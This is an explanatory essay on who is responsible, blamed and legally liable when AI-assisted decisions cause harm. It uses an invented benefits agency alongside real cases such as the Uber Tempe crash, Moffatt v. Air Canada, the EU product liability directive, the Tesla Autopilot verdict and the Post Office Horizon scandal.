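Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often equate responsibility with legal liability and so overlook its other parts, such as the duty to explain what happened. An assessor should ask separately who caused a harm, who is to blame, who must explain it and who must repair it.

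Suppose a payroll clerk accidentally reports a wage payment of £1,480 twice, and a family receives a false demand for repayment. The clerk helped cause the harm, as did everyone who passed the error along. Blame depends on what each person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. A manager who had read several complaints about duplicate wages and done nothing would be much more to blame than the clerk. The head of the overpayments office may have to explain the error to the family even if she did nothing wrong. The agency must withdraw the demand and refund any money paid, whoever was at fault.

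The agency can decide in advance who must explain an error and who must repair it. It can't assign causation or blame in advance, because those depend on what people do. But it can give the people who will have to answer for an error the knowledge and power to prevent it.

### Whether AI creates a special gap

Some philosophers think such arrangements cannot always work. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could control it and predict what it would do. The maker and operator of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behaviour, so on this view it would be unjust to blame them for it, and the machine itself is not something that can be blamed.

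Critics reply that familiar ideas of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all of these cases. *In the loop, out of sync*, a paper on how the public assigns blame for AI errors, attributes this argument to Köhler and colleagues and cites similar reasoning by Peter Königs. Königs also challenged believers in the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would matter. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates any such gap. He argued that we hold people responsible in several ways, some of which remain available when a machine causes the harm.

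The agency example can test the two positions. Suppose its tool retrains itself every month on caseworkers' decisions, and in the sixth month it starts to misread the records of people with two part-time jobs, so fifty families receive false demands. Nobody at the developer or the agency could have predicted this specific error, which supports Matthias. But it was foreseeable that a tool which keeps changing would sometimes get worse. If the agency deployed each new version without testing it on old files, it was negligent, so there is no responsibility gap.

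Suppose the agency did test each version carefully, but the error was too rare to show up. Perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias seems to be right about this case, but it is not obviously special to AI. If a lorry's brakes fail after a proper service, we may call it an accident without doubting our idea of responsibility. *In the loop, out of sync* reports that even believers in the gap accept that whether one arises depends heavily on the context, and that meaningful human control can prevent it.

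Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci offered the agency a more useful account in 2021, when they argued that there are four responsibility gaps. The first concerns culpability, the main subject of dispute between Matthias and his critics. The second opens when people can't explain their own decisions to those affected, as when a caseworker doesn't understand why the tool flagged a family. The third opens when officials can't account for a system to the public. The fourth concerns duties before any harm occurs, since engineers may not realise that preventing false demands is part of their job.

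The fifty families need an explanation and their money back whether or not anyone is to blame, so the agency can promise both in advance without first settling the philosophical dispute. But whoever is assigned to explain must know enough about the tool to do so, and an organisation that always pays and never finds anyone at fault may have little reason to take more care.

### The moral crumple zone

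People sometimes blame the wrong person for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the aircraft's nose when he needed to lower it. The stall warning made this mistake harder to correct. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the warning, so the warning came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors,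 but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that the pilots had limited control over a situation that designers, managers and regulators had helped to create, though she does not claim that they flew well. She also traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people do badly at sudden takeovers. By that standard, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

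Not every accident has a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25 technicians mostly escaped blame, and Elish suggests two reasons. They could learn of a malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines immediately and they could, at least in theory, have intervened. A caseworker whose signature is on a false demand is in that position.

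### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

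| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still out of the car's path | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
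| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as she took the wheel | Steered left, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software gave Vasquez no alert during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe.

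The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an independent track test also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down greatly.

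Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

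The investigators also found many problems at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the staff in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make in the eleven months to February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award a few months before the crash. Uber trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, but its software didn't account for them. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

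The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. I would object less strongly, because a predictable lapse can still be the driver's fault. But the more predictable it was, the more the company should have done to prevent it.

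Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it referred the question of charges to another county's attorney, who found no basis for holding the company criminally liable (Polk, 2019). She gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with no second employee in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time.

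Vasquez had real control and didn't use it, so she deserves some of the blame. But she is still partly a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that belongs to the company, because the company controlled more of the causes than she did. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had put a second person back in the car, installed an alarm for drivers who looked away, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

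### Whom the public blames

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds beyond a few unlucky cases. They ran five experiments with invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and a second was supposed to correct the first's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale for blame and, in the earlier studies, for causing the death.

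When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more.

| Study | People in the analysis | Extra blame on the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Online, cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Online, human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Online, a choice between hitting one person and five | 389 | 3.6 points |
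| 4. Realistic newspaper reports | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. The same kind of reports, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

People seem to blame a machine less when a human is also involved. In the first study, the driving machine's blame score was 68 when another machine monitored it, but 57 when a human did, even though it behaved identically in both cases.

All five differences are statistically significant, but the last is tiny, and it comes from the sample that best represents the public. I therefore expect a real but possibly small tendency to blame the machine less. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people who hear about a real crash will see emotional details and read others' opinions, which could shift their judgement either way.

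These results bear on the earlier worry that a caseworker at the agency can share the blame with the tool if she approves a wrong recommendation but not if she overturns a right one. A rough calculation from the first study puts a human monitor's blame score at about 85 for wrongly overriding the machine and 76 for failing to correct it. If the same holds in a benefits office, a caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation would share the blame with the tool, but her own blame would be only a little lower than if she had overturned a right one.

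In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied how people assign fault when a machine hands a decision to a person who is badly placed to take it. Jury-eligible participants read about a crash involving a partly automated car or a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. They put most of the fault on the human who received the handoff, even when that person probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. Avery calls this "fumble bias." When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. They assigned more fault to parties they thought were more capable of moral choice. Avery found that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct the bias.

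Avery's result is more troubling than the preference for blaming humans. Blaming a human somewhat more than a machine for a similar mistake may be defensible, since only the human could have felt an obligation to do better. Blaming someone who had no fair chance to do better is harder to defend.

Evidence of bad design may not help the operator either. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which 780 people read that a patient died after a hospital's AI system wrongly gave the case low priority. In the second experiment, some participants also read that the system failed to respond to the considerations that mattered and that nobody properly understood its limits. They held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible than other participants did, though the effects were fairly small. Their ratings of the nurse who operated the system did not measurably differ. Whether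 the nurse had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary also made little difference to how responsible participants held her.

If the public judges benefits decisions the same way, an inquiry that exposes the developer's mistakes won't necessarily clear the caseworker of blame. The agency would do better to change her position before anything goes wrong.

### The responsibility table

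The assessor can find mismatches by returning to the map of the decision and asking four questions about each failure on it: who could have prevented it, who knew or should have known about it, who had the authority to stop it, and who must explain it and put it right. Each answer should be a particular post or office rather than "the organisation", so that there is someone to contact. The answers should also describe current practice, even where it differs from the procedures manual.

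An accountability gap exists wherever the people who must answer for a failure are not the people who could have controlled it. The table shows three failures at the invented agency.

| Failure | Could have prevented it | Knew or should have known | Could stop it | Must explain and repair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer reports wages twice, and the tool finds an overpayment | The developer, by checking for duplicates | The developer, which expected caseworkers to spot them | The caseworker, given 20 minutes and a bank statement | The caseworker explains; the agency refunds | The caseworker answers for a check she has no time to make |
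| A change in the benefit rules makes the tool less accurate | The policy team, by asking for a new test first | The policy team and the appeals department | The agency's director | Nobody in particular | Those who know can't stop the tool, and the director hears nothing |
| Deductions continue after a family has repaid its debt | The payments team, by ending them automatically | The payments team, which sees the balance | The caseworker, who doesn't see it | The caseworker explains; the payments team refunds | The team that knows can't act, and the caseworker who can act doesn't know |

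The agency can close an accountability gap by giving more control to the person who is accountable, or by making the person with control accountable. It needs to do both for duplicate wages. The developer should add the missing check and be accountable for it, and the manager who sets the caseload should be accountable for cases nobody had time to examine. That manager should sign a statement of how many proper checks the staff can make each month, so that nobody can later claim the 4.8 minutes was the caseworker's choice.

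The rule change needs a named person to be responsible for it and a way to keep that person informed. The policy team could be required to tell the director about every change that affects the tool, and the appeals department could report monthly on successful appeals. The director would then decide whether to pause the tool and be accountable for that decision. The deductions are the easiest to fix, because the payments team can see when the balance reaches zero and could be authorized to stop collecting.

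The "knew" column will probably cause the most argument, because people may not want to put in writing that they know about a weakness when that could be used against them later. But if an agency leaves the column blank, it won't find out who knew until a family's lawyer asks.

The map will also miss some failures, as the example of the fifty families shows, so the table needs one more row for harms nobody anticipated. The agency could make the director responsible for explaining and repairing these harms without implying that the director is to blame for them.

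### Naming an owner for an AI agent

Much current advice about AI agents is to name one accountable person rather than use the table. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) discusses an article that MIT Sloan Management Review published with Boston Consulting Group that September. Of the 29 experts on the article's panel who replied, 72% agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. The article recommends that organisations "Name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible.

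Naming an owner helps because an agent may plan a task, collect records, send messages and update files, with different people looking after each part. Without a named owner, a family that complains could go from office to office. The owner at least has to find out what happened.

SmarterArticles objects that an organisation may assign responsibility to the nearest employee, who didn't design the agent, can't fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. The same MIT Sloan article also recommends governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that uses it, but dividing responsibility in a way that works is much harder than putting a name on a form.

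Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, and their findings suggest that something like this already happens with simpler tools. In some jobs, the AI effectively made decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain them to the customer. One worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark." The researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so the study can't show how common the problem is or how managers would describe it.

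Both the advice and the objection seem right to me, because they concern different duties. One person can take on the duty to explain and to organise repairs, but not all the blame, which should still depend on who knew what and who could have acted. The owner also needs enough power to do the job.

Suppose the agency replaces its tool with an agent that writes to employers for missing records and sends out demands. It names a team leader as the agent's owner, but she has no real control over it. The developer can update the underlying model overnight without telling her, only the IT department can switch the agent off, and the director decides how many cases it handles.

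The agency can check this before launch by asking her, on an ordinary working day, to stop the agent, find out why it sent a particular demand and withdraw that demand. If she needs someone else's permission for any of these, the agency should either give her that power or name the person who has it. She should also be told about each model update in advance and be able to refuse it until someone has tested it. If the agency will give those powers only to the director, the director should be the owner.

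## Checking who is legally liable

The invented agency has decided who will explain and repair each kind of failure, but its decision doesn't bind a court. Before launch, the agency should find out whom a family could legally sue if it received a false demand. The answer depends on the country, the kind of harm and the date, because several of the relevant rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

### What a claimant has to prove

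People harmed by a wrong recommendation have five main routes to compensation.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What an opaque tool hides from her |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed her care was careless, and this caused her loss | What the developer tested and what the deployer knew |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused a kind of damage the law covers | How the tool works and why it failed |
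| Negligent misrepresentation | Someone carelessly gave her false information, and she reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Little, if she kept a copy |
| Discrimination law | Someone treated her worse because of a protected characteristic, or a neutral practice put her group at a disadvantage | How the tool treated everyone else |
| Contract | The other party broke a term | Whether the tool performed as promised |

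Negligence covers the widest range of conduct. California's general rule, as the state's legislature summarised it in 2025, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Under such a rule, a family suing the developer in the example might have to show that it never tested its tool on duplicate wage reports, and the evidence for that is in the developer's files.

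The caseworker's part in the decision makes causation harder to prove, because the developer can argue that she would have made the same mistake without its tool. In the agency's first trial, 280 wrong decisions followed wrong advice, and in 180 of them (64%) the caseworker had been right before she saw the advice. That share would help the family, since a civil claimant usually has to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. With the second trial's screen, the caseworker had changed her mind in only 60 of the 160 wrong decisions (38%), so the agency's better safeguard would weaken the remaining victims' case against the developer.

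The family could answer that nobody would have opened its file if the tool hadn't flagged it. Courts may also be reluctant to decide one case on group averages. Suing the agency mostly avoids the difficulty, since an employer is normally liable for its employees' mistakes as well as for its own choice of tool.

### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

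British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers need not check one part of it against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

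The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that produced a clear term might do better.

If a chatbot on the invented agency's website told a family it had 60 days to appeal when it had only 30, the family could make a similar claim. The tool's advice to the caseworker is different, because the family never saw it and so could not have relied on it.

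California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can present evidence that someone else was at fault.

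AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, so the claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. It may also give defendants more reason to blame a person. If the invented agency were in California, the developer could not argue that its tool acted on its own, but it could argue that the caseworker should have caught the error.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), some claimants do not have to prove carelessness. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

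The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect.

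The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as the behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration. They also state that warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe. A claimant could therefore use the experiments on automation bias to argue that a developer should have expected reviewers to miss errors, even if the manual told them to check everything. Courts have not yet decided whether the point about machine operators also applies to someone reading a recommendation.

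The directive also deals with tools that keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. For the kinds of damage the directive covers, this closes most of the gap that Matthias described. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone at the time. It isn't enough that the developer's own tests missed the defect. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

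To see how the rules on evidence work, imagine that a hospital's new tool recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help in several steps:

1. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
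2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It also does so if the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if this is the kind of damage such a defect typically causes.
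4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain the inner workings of the AI system to qualify for this help.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. These rules should help with opaque tools, but much will depend on what courts regard as plausible, excessive and likely.

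### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional uses. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim under it.

If the invented agency were in an EU country, a family that paid a false demand of £1,200 would therefore have no claim under the directive for the money. If the demand caused a parent to develop clinically recognised depression, the directive could in principle cover the harm and any resulting loss of income. But a court would first have to find that a tool that misjudges debts lacks the "safety" people are entitled to expect, and it is far from obvious that it would. The directive doesn't affect the family's rights under other laws, so they may have other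 claims, including under the GDPR, the law behind the SCHUFA ruling.

The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims in September 2022. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page on the proposal's history, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a presumption of causation that defendants could rebut. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). As of 1 January 2026, fault-based claims over AI generally depended on each country's own law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

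On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over reviving such rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should face the same standard. In an interview shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, an Italian who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

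On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the Swedish centre-right said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability.

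Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the product liability directive will already treat AI like a charger if it injures someone. Benifei's point is stronger, since the family that loses £1,200 needs compensation and a fine would not provide it. But the withdrawn proposal might not have helped that family either. The think tank cep noted that the proposal excluded claims where an AI system had only provided information for a decision. The invented tool does roughly that, so lawmakers who want to help such families would have to write a different law.

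A study that the European Parliament published in July 2025 found both the withdrawn proposal and the new directive inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

### When the user was also careless

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

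In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to the car site Carscoops. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jurors decided Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver inattentive. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

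The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July. That month, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal could change the amount Tesla owes or remove its liability.

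The verdict contrasts with the Tempe crash, after which only the driver faced criminal charges. A civil court can find both a careless driver and the manufacturer responsible. Developers should not assume they are safe from liability because a person was supposed to be watching.

The EU directive is stricter on this point. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Suppose a patient suffers £90,000 of damage, and a court considers the tool's developer one third responsible and the nurse two thirds. If each had to pay only their own share, the developer would owe £30,000. Under the directive, the patient could claim the full £90,000 from the developer, which might then try to recover some of it from the hospital under national law. The patient's own carelessness could still reduce the award.

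### When the vendor does the screening

Companies use Workday's software to screen job applicants. One applicant, Mobley, sued Workday itself, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, not an employer. In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But the court allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening and rejecting applicants for them. Federal law can treat such an agent as an employer.

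The surviving federal claims depend on disparate impact, which requires proof that a practice disadvantages a protected group but not that anyone intended it. A rejected applicant can't see this in her own case. She needs to know what happened to the other applicants, and the vendor and the employers hold those records. A family at the invented agency would have the same problem, because no single letter would show that caseworkers let through more false demands on minority claimants than on others.

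The case against Workday has grown since 2024. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed other applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing two federal appeals courts that agree. In June 2026, a ruling required Workday to face claims under California law too, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). These rulings decide which claims can go ahead and don't establish that the software discriminated.

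Federal policy has moved against disparate-impact claims. Chang (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, cites an executive order of April 2025 that made it US policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". The order tells federal agencies to give enforcement a low priority, but it can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The court's reasoning about Workday is relevant to the invented developer because the more of a decision a customer hands over to a vendor, the harder it becomes for the vendor to say that it only supplies software. That argument may not work outside employment law.

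### Contracts that move the loss

Contracts can leave customers with losses that product liability law doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. If a customer does this and the agent pays a fraudulent invoice for $5,000, the bank will point to its warning. Even in the EU, the new directive would not make the agent's developer pay, because the loss is purely financial. The customer would have to rely on the developer's terms, which may also disclaim the loss, or on banking and consumer law that overrides them.

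The directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but only for the damage it covers. The parties to a contract can still negotiate liability for financial losses, and the invented agency's contract with its developer could matter more than any of the court cases.

With the second trial's screen, about 400 wrong recommendations a month would still get through. Suppose half of them are false demands, and each costs the agency £250 in investigation, withdrawal and compensation. The agency would spend £50,000 a month, or £600,000 a year. If the contract caps the developer's liability at £150,000 a year, the agency bears at least £450,000 even when every error is the developer's fault. Once its liability reaches the cap, the developer has little financial reason to fix further errors.

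The family isn't a party to this contract, so a clause calling the tool "advisory only" doesn't normally take away the family's rights. For the same reason, the family usually can't sue for breach of contract.

### Questions for a lawyer before launch

The agency's lawyer will need the map of the decision, the trial results and the draft contract. The agency should ask at least these questions:

1. **Which rules apply on the launch date?** In the EU, a tool that entered the market before 9 December 2026 falls under the old directive. A later update, or the tool's own continued learning, may change it so much that the law treats it as a new product.
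2. **What can a family claim for a false demand?** Getting the £1,200 back may require only an appeal. Compensation for bank charges, distress or illness may need a lawsuit, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for money alone. A public agency may also have special protections or time limits.
3. **Could the agency count as the manufacturer?** This could happen under the EU directive if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it without the developer's involvement. The lawyer should say whether retraining the tool on caseworkers' decisions would have this effect.
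4. **Who pays under the contract?** The agency should ask what the cap covers, whether the developer must repay it for successful claims, and whether insurance covers the rest. It should try to remove the cap for errors the developer knew about, such as duplicate wages.
5. **Does the contract give the agency access to evidence?** If a court orders disclosure, the agency may need records that only the developer has.
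6. **Who answers for what the letters and any chatbot tell claimants?** Someone should check every deadline and right of appeal in them before launch.
7. **What must the agency do if it finds a gap between groups?** It should ask this before testing for one, because ignoring a known disparity may be worse in law than never having measured it.
8. **Can a claimant obtain the trial results?** They would show that the agency knew its caseworkers missed 40% of wrong recommendations. Skipping the trial wouldn't necessarily protect the agency, since a court can ask what it should have known.
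9. **Is the caseworker personally at risk?** The agency should find out whether a claimant could sue her or a regulator discipline her. It should promise in writing to cover her costs if she had too little time for a proper check.

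## Making failures traceable and open to challenge

The agency's responsibility table names a manager who must answer for cases that nobody had time to examine, but the manager can't do that if the agency can't later identify those cases. A family can't hold anyone to account if it has no way to show that the tool was wrong, and a court can order the developer to disclose evidence only if someone kept it. Before launch, the agency therefore has to decide what to record and how people outside the agency can dispute a decision, then check that both arrangements work.

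### What to record for each decision

Suppose a family complains in September about a repayment demand that a caseworker approved in March. By then the developer has updated the tool twice and the employer has corrected its wage return. If an official runs the case again, the tool will find no overpayment, and nobody will be able to tell how the demand arose. The agency has to save the evidence as it stood in March.

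| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's version and settings | Which other decisions came from the same version | That this version worked properly |
| The inputs, as they stood that day | That the employer's return listed £1,480 twice | That the return was true |
| The recommendation, word for word | What the tool advised | Why the tool advised it |
| What the reviewer's screen showed | That the conflicting bank statement was in front of her | That she read it |
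| The time taken and the files opened | That she did not do a 20-minute check in three minutes | That 20 minutes with the file open was a check |
| The final decision, with name and time | Whose login approved the demand | That she was free to refuse |
| Her reasons | What she was willing to sign | What actually persuaded her |
| Every later change to these records | Who altered the evidence, and when | That nobody bypassed the log |

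The agency should store each recommendation, because it may not be able to recreate one later. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may withdraw an old version. If the tool is an AI agent, the agency should also store the instructions the tool worked under and every message it sent to anyone outside the agency.

The time record is much better at showing that a check was skipped than that a real one took place. Written reasons are even weaker evidence, because most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent.

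Good records also let the agency use one complaint to help people who never complained. If it sends 200 false demands each month and only 5% of families appeal, the rate Cigna expected from its patients, it will hear from ten of them. If one appeal reveals a duplicate wage report, an agency that didn't store the inputs can correct only that case. If it stored them, an official can search for other cases in which the same employer reported the same sum twice on the same date, and write to those families.

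These records cover only the payments the tool flagged. To investigate a missed overpayment or underpayment, the agency would also need the version and inputs for at least a random sample of the payments the tool did not flag.

### The Post Office Horizon case

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a subpostmaster counted less cash than that, the Post Office treated the difference as their debt.

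Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. At an outlet of the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, a screen failed to close after someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the key recorded the same delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries instead of one, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A subpostmaster could ring a helpline, but she had to declare that her accounts balanced before she could carry on trading. Many covered shortfalls from their savings. Others signed for cash they did not have, and prosecutors charged them with false accounting. The Post Office, which claimed the money, also investigated the claims and brought most of the prosecutions. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015.

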